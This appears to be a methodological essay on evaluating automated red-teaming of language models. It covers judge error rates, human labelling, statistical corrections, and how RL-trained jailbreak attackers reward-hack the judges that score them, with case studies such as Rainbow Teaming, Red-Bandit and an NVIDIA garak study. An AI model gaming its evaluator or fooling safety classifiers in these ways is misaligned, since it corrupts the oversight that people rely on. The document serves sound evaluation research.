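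Smaller differences changed with the judge. By human labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests against Llama 2 and 5.0% against Llama 3, which is nearly the same. HarmBench's classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 2 look weaker, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama 3 look weaker. The classifier missed 14 cases where Llama 3 complied with a request for misinformation, and the moderation tool flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons.

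That comparison was between targets, but a judge that often misses misinformation could also favor one attacker over another. If a fine-tuned attacker has learned to elicit fake news and a prompted attacker elicits many kinds of harm, the judge will miss a larger share of the fine-tuned attacker's successes. Researchers can check for this by reporting success separately for each kind of harm.

### False positives add up over repeated attempts

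Under ASR@K, one false positive is enough to count a goal as achieved. If all K replies are harmless and the judge's errors are independent, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of a false success, with the FPR in place of p:

1 − (1 − FPR)^K

| FPR | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

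A judge that correctly labels 99% of harmless replies would count 63% of goals as achieved after 100 attempts at each, even if the attacker never succeeded.

Giving both attackers the same total computation can make the judge's errors very unequal. In the earlier example, the fine-tuned attacker made ten attempts per goal and the zero-shot attacker about 705. At an FPR of 1%, the fine-tuned attacker would get false successes on about 10% of the goals it never achieved, and the zero-shot attacker would get them on 99.9% of its own.

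A judge's errors are seldom independent. If a judge flags every refusal that mentions bombs and no other harmless reply, its average false positive rate might be 1%, but all the false successes would fall on the few goals about bombs, however many attempts the attacker made. The table is a reasonable warning for a judge that errs at random, but it is too pessimistic for one that errs on particular topics. To find out which kind of judge they have, a tester can run harmless replies for each goal through it and count the goals that get at least one false success.

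Nguyen and colleagues point out that if an attack stops when one judge reports success, that judge also affects which replies a second judge will see. A false positive then ends the search early and makes the attacker look fast as well as successful. Checking the flagged replies afterwards removes the false successes, but it can't recover real ones that the attacker might have found with its remaining attempts.

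### Near chance on the hard cases

In the most pessimistic study of judges, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. The attacks were plain requests, PAIR, Best-of-N, GCG, and a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search. None used a fine-tuned attacker. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful.

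Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled replies, chosen so that half the replies for each combination of attack and target were harmful. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and many of the judges did little better. When the targets were answering plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% accurate on the larger Gemma model's. Changing the threshold for calling a reply harmful didn't fix this, because the judges often scored harmless replies as high as harmful ones.

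These errors changed the ranking of the attacks. When Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each measured success rate by StrongREJECT's precision for that attack, Best-of-N went from the highest success rate to the lowest in one comparison. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so there are many chances for a false positive.

The paper's summary of its labels appears to swap two percentages. It lists 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts give the reverse, which also fits the paper's remark that higher levels of harm had fewer samples. If the counts are right, only about 22% of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged were truly harmful. That is worrying because many papers rely on StrongREJECT, although heavy sampling by attacks like Best-of-N may have lowered the figure.

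The main limit of the study is that people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This leaves out most plain refusals, which make up most replies to harmful requests and which nearly every judge classifies correctly. A judge that classifies 900 plain refusals correctly and guesses on 100 difficult replies will be about 95% accurate overall but only 50% accurate on the difficult ones. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges rejected the same 918 of 1,040 replies to GCG and accepted the same 10, so they disagreed only on the other 112. The accuracies in *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore don't describe how these judges perform on all the replies in an experiment. We also can't tell from the study how many real successes StrongREJECT missed, because people didn't label the replies it rejected.

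Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found much higher accuracy on two existing sets of human-labeled replies. On 400 replies that included refusals, HarmBench's classifier was 88.3% accurate and a version of StrongREJECT was 89.5% accurate. StrongREJECT was 93.0% accurate on 330 replies without refusals, so easy refusals don't fully explain the high scores. Replies that one judge has already misclassified may be unusually hard for others. Mu also used StrongREJECT's written scoring rules with a 27-billion-parameter model, while Schwinn and colleagues used the small fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT.

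High accuracy can be misleading too. Only 73 of Mu's 330 replies were real successes, so a judge that flagged nothing would have been 78% accurate. One judge in the same test was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the replies it flagged were harmless.

### Human labels for each attacker

The most direct remedy is to have people label a sample of each attacker's replies. A tester can't rely on a judge's published error rates, because they depend heavily on the replies being judged. On Gao's 596 replies, HarmBench's classifier had a true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 16%. On Wan and colleagues' GCG replies, it missed 21 of the 48 successes and flagged 6 of the 992 harmless replies, so the rates were 56% and 0.6%. The rates probably differ because Wan's set had many misinformation requests, which the classifier handled badly, and Gao's had more borderline harmless replies.

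The sample should include replies that the judge didn't flag, because otherwise it can't be used to check for missed successes. *SynChain* (2026), which tests attacks on agents that operate computers, describes a good design. People checked 100 records of the agent's actions, drawn at random within each setting regardless of whether the attack had worked. They didn't see the original labels or the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 96 records, and the other four were all false positives. The paper reports no statistical evidence of systematic disagreement (p = 0.125). But with only four disagreements, that is the smallest p-value the test can give, so it couldn't have detected a bias towards false positives.

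The labellers shouldn't know which attacker produced a reply. In Boreiko and colleagues' study, two team members labelled 2,000 replies without knowing the attack or the target. Hiding the attacker is harder if it has collapsed, because its replies may be easy to recognize. Mixing both attackers' replies and removing obvious repeated phrases would help, as long as the edits don't change how harmful a reply is.

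A fair comparison needs the judge's error rates for each attacker separately. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports labels for 279 replies, which give a pooled false positive rate of 9.6% and a true positive rate of 85.2%. At these rates, a measured attack success rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of about 53%, while a measured 10% corresponds to less than 1%. If the judge made more false positives on one attacker's replies than on the other's, correcting both with the pooled rates would overestimate the first attacker's success rate and underestimate the second's.

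Human labellers also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that if testers treat human labels as the truth, the judge's estimated TPR and FPR measure its agreement with the labellers, including their errors. While labelling, Wan and colleagues noticed that someone with programming experience can tell whether a piece of code would work but may accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country. They used human labels from only one person, so they describe those labels as a reference point and not as the truth.

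### Corrected rates and their margins

Once people have labelled a sample, the tester can estimate TPR and FPR for each attacker and put them into the formula. The difficulty is that errors in those estimates carry over into the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − a)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + a² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here m is the measured rate over n replies, and people have labelled n₀ replies as harmless and n₁ as harmful. Scoring more replies with the judge shrinks only the first term.

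In the earlier example, the true rates are 23.1% and 17.6%. If each attacker produces 2,000 independent replies and people label a random 200 from each, the fine-tuned attacker's corrected lead is 5.4 points, plus or minus 10.2. The tester still can't tell which attacker is better. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the margin of error would be 3.9 points, so most of the uncertainty comes from having so few labels.

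In this case the tester would do better to ignore the judge. Calculating both success rates directly from the same 200 human labels gives a margin of 7.9 points. The judge helps only if it is accurate enough. The formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues implies that, for a judge equally good at recognizing harmful and harmless replies, correction beats direct labelling only above these levels, even with unlimited judge calls:

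| True success rate | Accuracy the judge needs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 5% | 96% |

None of the seven language-model judges tested was accurate enough on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot replies, but one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Several other methods combine a few human labels with many judge labels:

- Prediction-powered inference adds to the measured rate the average difference between the human and judge labels on the sample. In the example above, it gives a margin of 7.4 points, slightly better than human labels alone. The sample has to come from the same attacker's replies, because Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the method becomes biased if the true success rate differs between the sample and the test.
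- Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, and make the test stricter to allow for uncertainty about TPR and FPR. They too found a large loss of statistical power from having to estimate the judge's error rates.
- *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to estimate the failure rate from a small set that both people and the judge have labelled and a much larger set with only the judge's labels.

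A simpler correction multiplies the measured ASR by the judge's precision, as Schwinn and colleagues did and as Gao recommends. It needs labels only for flagged replies, but the product equals TPR × a, where a is the true ASR, so it leaves out the successes that the judge missed. It can also favor an attacker whose successes are easier for the judge to detect.

Precision measured on one attacker may not hold for another, even if TPR and FPR are the same for both. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, precision is 95% when half the attacks succeed and 49% when one in twenty does. In the example with measured rates of 40% and 20%, precision is about 52% for the fine-tuned attacker at an FPR of 25% and 79% for the prompted one. Multiplying both measured rates by the prompted attacker's 79% would preserve the fine-tuned attacker's misleading two-to-one lead.

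With repeated attempts, the tester also has to consider how many flagged replies each goal has. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) estimates the chance that a goal with k flagged replies has at least one real success as

1 − (1 − precision)^k

When half of the replies a judge flags are actually harmful, one flagged reply has a 50% chance of being harmful, and five have a 97% chance of including at least one harmful reply if the judge's errors are independent. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first. But if a judge repeats the same mistake on a goal, the fifth flagged reply adds little evidence to the first. One combination of attack and target had only 65 flagged replies, and when people labelled all of them, the success rate fell from 36.7% to 11.7%.

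### Several judges

If three judges each have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% and make independent errors, requiring all three to agree cuts the FPR to 0.1% but lowers the TPR to 73%. If they all make the same errors, requiring agreement leaves both rates unchanged.

Judges share many errors. Schwinn and colleagues found several requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. The judges' average scores didn't clearly match human ratings either. A judge was much less accurate than usual on replies that all the others got wrong.

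The accuracies come from flagged replies, which makes them a poor guide to whole experiments but useful here, because testers usually seek a second opinion on replies that the first judge flagged. A second judge that performs at chance on these replies will discard the same proportion of real and false successes. ASR will fall, which looks like greater rigour, but precision will stay the same.

Requiring judges to agree can also discard most of the real successes. Wan and colleagues' eight judges unanimously accepted only 10 of the replies to GCG, although the human labeller counted 48 successes.

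Using several judges helps show whether a result depends on the choice of judge. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared each multi-turn attack's success rate under its original judge with its rate when three judges had to agree. The rates fell most for attacks whose original judges were permissive, so part of the apparent difference between attacks came from their judges. A fine-tuned attacker's lead is more convincing if it holds under every reasonable judge. But judges can make the same mistakes, so even a consistent lead needs to be checked against some human labels.

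### Stricter definitions of harm

Some disagreements between judges come from different definitions of success. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. Many of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

The loosest common definition counts any reply that isn't a refusal, and a program can check it by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". A stricter one asks whether the reply would help someone do harm. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built the StrongREJECT judge around this idea. It scores a reply as

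(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that agrees to help but contains nothing useful scores close to zero.

Souly and colleagues compared nine judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies to 17 attacks. Searching for refusal phrases overstated the average score by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier had almost no bias. On one target, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlation with the human ranking of the attacks was 0.90 for the fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, 0.82 for HarmBench's classifier, and −0.39 for refusal phrases. The negative correlation means that attacks that ranked high by refusal phrases tended to rank low with people.

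The reason appears to be that attacks that prevent refusals well often make the target's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested this on a model that rarely refused, and the attacks that worked best against refusals elsewhere tended to lower the quality of its answers. A loose definition can therefore reward the wrong skill in a comparison of attackers. A fine-tuned attacker that has learned to prevent refusals by confusing the target could beat a prompted attacker under the loose definition and lose under a stricter one.

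How strictly to define a harmful response depends on the purpose of the test. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to judge whether the target tried to comply, so harmful instructions could count even if they wouldn't work. That suits a tester who wants to know whether safety training worked. Whether the instructions work matters more when estimating what a real attacker would gain. Wan and colleagues combined the two approaches. They counted any response that gave steps for weapons or hacking, but counted fake news only if it had a plausible harmful consequence.

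The definition of success also includes the cutoff on a rating scale. One of Wan and colleagues' judges rated replies from 1 to 5. Counting 3 and above as success gave an ASR of 4.6%, and counting only 5 gave 1.3%. Researchers should fix the definition, including the cutoff, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, they could choose the version that favors their preferred attacker.

### Programs as judges

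For some attack goals, judging success doesn't require judging harm. A program can check whether a shop's chatbot revealed a discount code, or whether an agent sent a file or cancelled an order. This check takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time.

Better design can fix most of the errors in the shop's original program. Comparing the reply with the actual code and using a new random code in every conversation would remove nearly all the false positives from invented codes. The tester can also have people read a sample of the conversations the program marked as failures, to catch some of the disguised leaks it still misses.

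Checking what an agent did is more reliable than checking what it wrote, because an agent may report sending a file when it didn't. *SynChain* used a language model as the judge, but the judge based its verdicts on evidence of what the agent had carried out. A program that reads the list of sent files would leave even less to interpretation.

Programs can't check whether a reply is useful propaganda or a convincing threat, so a study that relies on them alone covers a narrower range of goals. This changes what the study measures, since an attacker that excels at extracting secrets may be mediocre at eliciting misinformation. A study that needs both kinds of goal can report them separately, using programs to judge the outcomes they can check and human labels for each attacker on the rest.

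## What changes when an attacker is scored by the judge it was trained against?

Correcting for a judge's errors works only if its true and false positive rates on an attacker's replies stay put, and training against the judge can move them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a language-model judge's score as

score = true reward + bias + noise

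Reward hacking is optimization that raises the bias term in the judge's score while the true reward stays flat or falls. RL uses only the sum of the two, so it reinforces a judge's mistake as strongly as a real success.

Suppose an attacker has two wordings. The first gets a harmful reply 30% of the time, and the judge labels its replies correctly. The second never gets a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 60% of its replies. The starting model uses both equally often. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the ideal RL attacker uses the second wording exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, times as often as the first. A few-shot attacker that imitates the flagged attempts in proportion uses the second wording only twice as often as the first.

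| Attacker | Attempts with the second wording | Judged success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 50% | 45% | 15% |
| Few-shot | 67% | 50% | 10% |
| RL | 95% | 59% | 1.4% |

The judge ranks the attackers in the reverse of their true order. Its rules never changed, but its false positive rate was 35% on the zero-shot attacker's replies and 58% on the RL attacker's. Error rates measured before training would therefore give the wrong correction for the judge's scores.

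The attacker learns to exploit the judge only if the judge's mistakes earn it more reward than real successes do. If the first wording had worked 70% of the time, RL would have favoured it and raised both rates. Exploitation is therefore a greater danger with robust targets, where real successes are rare.

The few-shot attacker does less damage here because it selects only once. If the tester collected its flagged attempts, used them as new examples and repeated the process, each round would double the odds of the second wording, and after four or five rounds the few-shot attacker would match the RL attacker.

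### How far a score can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in ordinary language-model training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label 100,000 comparisons between replies, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as judges. They optimized a language model against these judges with either RL or best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one the judge scores highest. With both methods, the large model's score, which they treated as the true score, rose at first and later fell while the judge's score kept rising.

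If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- RL: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly overoptimization erodes it (this β is not the KL penalty). Best-of-n stays close to the starting model, with a divergence of only log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. RL's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. But Gao and colleagues found fairly similar true scores when the two methods had the same judge score, and RL eventually reached a higher peak. The main difference is that RL can push the judge's score much further. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping early and didn't improve the true score at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

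Random error alone wouldn't make the true score fall. If true quality and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed, the real share of any gain in score is

Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(error)]

If the true score and the judge's error have equal variances, half of every gain in the judge's score is real, however hard the attacker optimizes. So if the true score falls, either the optimizer has found replies that the judge systematically misjudges, or the errors don't follow the distribution assumed here.

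A better-trained judge can withstand more optimization, but the improvement is slow. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, more optimization brings no real gain and may do harm. Doubling the divergence that a judge can support means squaring its training data, for example from a thousand comparisons to a million. The law fitted best-of-N as well as a method that shifts the model's probabilities towards high scores. Many red-teaming judges are general-purpose models with a prompt, so they have no obvious M, and a tester can't read a safe amount of training off this formula.

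### A frozen attacker that fooled its judge

Search can exploit a judge without any fine-tuning. This happened in Rainbow Teaming, which uses a frozen attacker to fill a grid with attacks. Its first version kept the prompts whose replies got the highest probability of "unsafe" from a classifier. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on it, reports in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that the search drifted towards text so unusual that the classifier marked safe replies as unsafe, and the grid filled with attacks that didn't work. The team switched to a judge that compares replies instead of scoring each one, which was harder to exploit.

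In the cybersecurity tests in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), the automatic judge recorded 100% success against all four targets, while human experts put the rate between 80% and 94%. The search had evaluated its prompts with a judge of the same design, so some of the extra successes may come from selecting prompts that fooled that kind of judge. Others may be ordinary false positives that would occur with any attacker.

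Researchers should therefore check how often the judge's verdicts influenced each attacker. The verdicts don't influence a zero-shot attacker unless someone used the judge to choose its prompt. A few-shot attacker usually goes through one round of selection, an evolutionary search goes through many, and an RL attacker is updated on every batch. In the 2022 DeepMind study, the RL attackers had the most exposure to the classifier that also produced the final scores.

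### What a second judge can reveal

The cleanest measurements come from training models to answer questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. The training judge and three stronger models from different companies then scored the same answers using the same rubrics. Because only the judge changed, any gap between the scores came from the judges.

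When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the score it gave rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how many of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training judge, the share was much lower, staying between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

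A second judge that resembles the training judge will miss some of the decline in answer quality. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also trained models on medical rubrics, then scored their answers on criteria that physicians had written and that training never used. The score from an outside judge fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A judge from the training judge's model family measured a smaller decline. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, it passed answers that the outside judge failed, compared with about a quarter before training.

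In that study, the decline appeared only when both the judge model and the criteria changed. When the outside judge applied the kind of criteria used in training, it recorded an improvement, from 26.6 to 32.1. A red-teaming study could miss a similar decline if its second judge uses the training judge's definition of harm, because an attacker may have learned to exploit the definition itself.

Scoring checkpoints with both judges can show when exploitation begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps and points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The same reasoning works for ASR. If a judge's true and false positive rates are fixed, and its true positive rate is higher, its measured ASR rises whenever the true ASR does. The ASRs measured by two such judges must therefore move in the same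 direction, apart from sampling error.

If the two judges' curves move in opposite directions, at least one judge's error rates must have changed. A widening gap is weaker evidence of such a change, because whenever the attacker really improves, the score from a judge that catches 90% of harmful replies will rise faster than the score from one that catches 50%.

### The NVIDIA study

Padmakumar and colleagues trained and tested their attacker at NVIDIA with goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding vulnerabilities in language models. They used 15 goals for training and kept six for testing. Most of the training goals involve insults, slurs, threats or sexual content. The test goals are technical, such as getting the target to write malware or to produce code that imports packages that don't exist.

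The trained attacker started as Qwen3-8B, an open model with ordinary safety training. For each training goal, the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote five yes/no questions for judging the target's reply. During RL, a judge model answered these questions, and its verdict determined the reward. The version that did best in validation used Gemma 3 12B as both target and judge. Training went through 36,220 attack-writing instructions three times, with five attempts per instruction on each pass, for a total of about 543,000 judged attempts. The zero-shot attacker was the original Qwen3-8B, given the same kind of detailed instructions.

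| Test | Fine-tuned | Zero-shot | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training goals, scored with the training rubrics | 85% | 33.89% | 51.1 points |
| New goals, scored with garak's detectors | 29.35% | 20.87% | 8.5 points |

For the first row, Qwen3-235B answered the rubric questions instead of Gemma. An attacker that had learned only to fool Gemma would have lost some of its score, but one that exploited a badly worded question could have kept its score. Qwen3-235B had also scored the validation attacks used to choose the checkpoint, so it wasn't a fully held-out judge.

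The second row uses detectors built from text patterns and other simple programs, which the fine-tuned attacker had never trained against. The zero-shot attacker also did worse here, although it had no training and so couldn't have overfit. If the fine-tuned attacker's success rate had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 52%. It fell much further, which suggests that the attacker's skill didn't carry over well, that the rubrics had overstated its success, or both.

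There is some evidence for each explanation. Success on some new goals peaked before the third pass through the training data, while success on the training goals was highest after it. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have overfitted to the training goals. The new goals were also quite unlike most of the training goals, so poor transfer would not be surprising.

The evidence for judge exploitation comes from Padmakumar and colleagues' early experiments, which used a single garak detector as the reward. The malware detector only checks whether a reply contains code. The attacker learned to make vague requests for a script, and the detector counted the resulting code as a success whether or not it was malware. In the main experiments, they found no significant examples of this behaviour, which they attribute to the variety of instructions and rubrics. They did not have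 people label the replies systematically, so they could have missed less obvious exploitation.

The detectors may also have missed real successes. Many malware attacks recorded as failures had elicited code that the detector didn't recognize, including code in PowerShell, a language it doesn't cover. Both attackers scored zero on some new goals because the generated instructions had changed the details of the goal, so the attacks aimed at something different from what the detector checked for. Such goals pull the average lead towards zero. If two of the six goals had this problem and all six counted equally, the lead on the other four would average 12.7 points.

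The zero-shot attacker's successful attacks were slightly more diverse on average, as measured by embeddings, but the more successful fine-tuned attackers also tended to be more diverse. Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for being unlike a set of zero-shot attacks. In one setting, this slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on the new ones, and the attacks became more diverse than the zero-shot attacker's. Training collapsed in the setting that had worked best without the extra reward.

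Every result comes from a single run, so the collapse could be partly due to chance. Chance could also partly explain why the attacker trained against Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma reached 37.8% on the new goals.

### Old and new goals, each with two judges

The goals and the judge changed together between the two tests, so the smaller lead can't be attributed to either. To separate them, a study has to score both attackers on old and new goals, using the training judge and a held-out judge for each. The two published leads fit very different results in the missing cells, as these invented figures show:

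| Goals and judge | Lead if the attacker mainly exploited the judge | Lead if its skill mainly failed to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Old goals, training judge | 51 | 51 |
| Old goals, held-out judge | 12 | 48 |
| New goals, training judge | 45 | 11 |
| New goals, held-out judge | 8.5 | 8.5 |

In the first case, changing the judge removes most of the lead, even on familiar goals. In the second, the lead remains under a new judge but disappears on new goals. A real study's results would probably fall between these two cases, and the effect of changing the judge might differ between familiar and new goals.

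The tester can fill in the missing cells without calling the target again, because the judges can score saved replies. Padmakumar and colleagues could have generated rubrics for the six new goals with the method they used for the old ones, and garak has detectors for the kinds of goal used in training. When both judges score the same replies, luck in sampling the attacks can't explain a difference between the judges. It can still explain a difference between old and new goals, especially with only six new ones.

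A smaller lead under the held-out judge doesn't prove that the fine-tuned attacker exploited its training judge, because the lead also shrinks when the held-out judge misses more successes. For example, if the training judge were perfect and the held-out judge caught 60% of harmful replies and never flagged a harmless one, the lead would fall from 51 points to 31 even though neither attacker had exploited the training judge.

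Human labels can show whether the fine-tuned attacker is exploiting the judge it was trained against, if the tester samples replies from each attacker on each set of goals. If that judge's false positive rate is much higher for the fine-tuned attacker than for the zero-shot one on the same goals, exploitation is a likely explanation, though a difference in reply style could have the same effect. Labelling replies from before and after training helps to separate these explanations.

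### Red-Bandit and judges that share errors

*Red-Bandit* used different judges for training and testing. The attacker is Mistral 7B with ten small trained add-ons, one for each style of attack. During the test, a selection rule tries the styles on the target and favours those that work. During training, Llama Guard scored the attacker's prompts without access to the target's replies. The test judges were a search for refusal phrases and HarmBench's classifier, and the attacker did well under both. The paper takes these results as evidence against reward hacking, arguing that an attacker overfitted to Llama Guard would have failed these tests.

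The argument rules out the possibility that training produced prompts that only looked dangerous to Llama Guard. The targets might have refused all such prompts, and both test judges would then have recorded low success. But an attacker can exploit one judge's mistakes and still do well under a second judge that makes some of the same mistakes.

Suppose 30 of an attacker's 100 replies are truly harmful and both judges catch them all. The training judge also flags 50 harmless replies, for a measured success rate of 80%. The second judge wrongly flags 30 of those 50, so its measured rate is 60%. That looks like strong independent support, although half of the replies it counts as successes are harmless. If a zero-shot attacker had a true and measured rate of 25%, the fine-tuned attacker would appear to lead by 35 points under the second judge, when its true lead was 5.

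Evidence from several fields suggests that judges do share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The effective number of independent votes from k judges is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

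where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured φ = 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 votes and two judges worth about 1.4.

The correlation between judges' errors depends partly on how closely the models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, with the largest effects often within one provider or model family. But changing the type of judge may not remove the correlation, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of automatic judge. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak training judge made about seven times as many exploited errors as the strong one, but the types of error appeared in nearly the same proportions. None of these studies tested red-teaming judges,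 but the four red-teaming judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also shared errors.

Red-Bandit's third judge, GPT-4o, often classified the attacks as unsuccessful, which is a warning sign. The paper concludes that GPT-4o was mistaken and leaves its results out. In the example given, the goal was a plan for stealing a car, and the target replied with generic steps for studying car theft and its prevention, such as gathering data and looking for patterns. GPT-4o called this safe, which seems reasonable. A search for refusal phrases would count the reply as a successful attack because the target didn't refuse.

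Red-Bandit's main results have the same confound as the NVIDIA study. With ten attempts per goal against Llama 2 7B, its two versions succeeded on 96.2% and 99.0% of goals when the phrase search was the judge, but on 69.0% and 65.5% when HarmBench's classifier was the judge. The goals came from different benchmarks, and the attackers had trained on different data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the judge.

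An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B comes closer to isolating what training added. It tested the attacker with and without RL, and with and without the rule that selects styles using feedback from the target:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without RL | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| With RL | 55.8% | 58.7% |

RL added 17.3 points without feedback but only 7.8 with it, or about eight of the 104 test goals. The four figures behind these differences all come from the phrase search. A much more direct test of the claim about reward hacking would be to score the four sets of replies with Llama Guard and HarmBench's classifier, and have people label a sample from each.

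## What does the result say about the target, other models and real attackers?

Even with a sound judge, matched budgets and a strong baseline, a comparison of attackers measures only how often each one succeeded against certain targets on certain goals. Papers draw four kinds of claim from such results, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This target has these failures | The successful attacks and the target's replies, checked by people or a program |
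| This target is safe at this budget | Few or no successes by the strongest attackers available, on many goals, with an upper bound on the rate |
| This kind of attacker is better in general | The same ranking across several targets, sets of goals, training runs and prompts |
| Real attackers would do as well | Tests with people, or with attackers that have the same access, time and information |

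### One success proves a failure

If the shop's chatbot reveals the real discount code once, that is enough to show that it can, regardless of the size of the experiment or how the attacker was trained. Someone still has to check that the success is real, and repeating the attack shows whether it works one time in two or one time in a thousand.

Both attackers' successes matter to the target's owner. In the earlier example with 200 goals, attacker A achieved 120 and attacker B achieved 100, including 90 that both achieved. The target therefore failed on 130 goals, or 65%, which is higher than either attacker's success rate. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, makes a similar point about its own search, which sometimes succeeds less often than the fixed attacks it starts from. A real attacker could use either the search or the fixed attacks, whichever works,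 and so could achieve at least the higher of the two success rates.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives this a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 300 attempts all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate per attempt is below 1%.

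That is weak assurance against an attacker who keeps trying. If p were at the limit, another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester who began by treating every value of p as equally likely would put that chance at about 50%.

The bound also depends on how the tester chose and judged the attempts. If the 300 attempts were 30 at each of ten goals, the sample for a claim about new goals is only ten, and the attacker might achieve up to 26% of such goals within 30 attempts. If the judge catches only 60% of harmful replies, the limit on p rises from 3/n to 5/n. And if the attacker revises its messages after each reply, its attempts aren't independent, so n has to be the number of complete searches.

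p is the success rate for one attacker's distribution of prompts. An attacker that has collapsed to a single useless message could send it 10,000 times and give an upper bound of 0.03%, but that bound would apply only to that message.

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) sent Llama 3.1 8B 75 harmful requests in English and got no unsafe replies, which puts the rate for such requests below about 4%. When Gaikwad sent machine translations of the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, 35 of the 375 replies (9.3%) were unsafe. A small classifier labelled the replies and no native speakers checked them, so the rates for individual languages are uncertain. But a tester who had read only the English result could easily have thought the model safer than it was. Gaikwad argues that automation can't fix this by itself, because an attacker can search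 a fixed list of harms thoroughly without revealing that the list is incomplete.

### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

A claim that one kind of attacker is better in general has to hold for targets outside the experiment. The largest relevant study, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, using 22 open models as attackers and 29 models as targets. Each attacker used up to four prompted methods, including PAIR and TAP, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. Panfilov and colleagues first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals wouldn't affect the results, but they didn't train any of them to attack.

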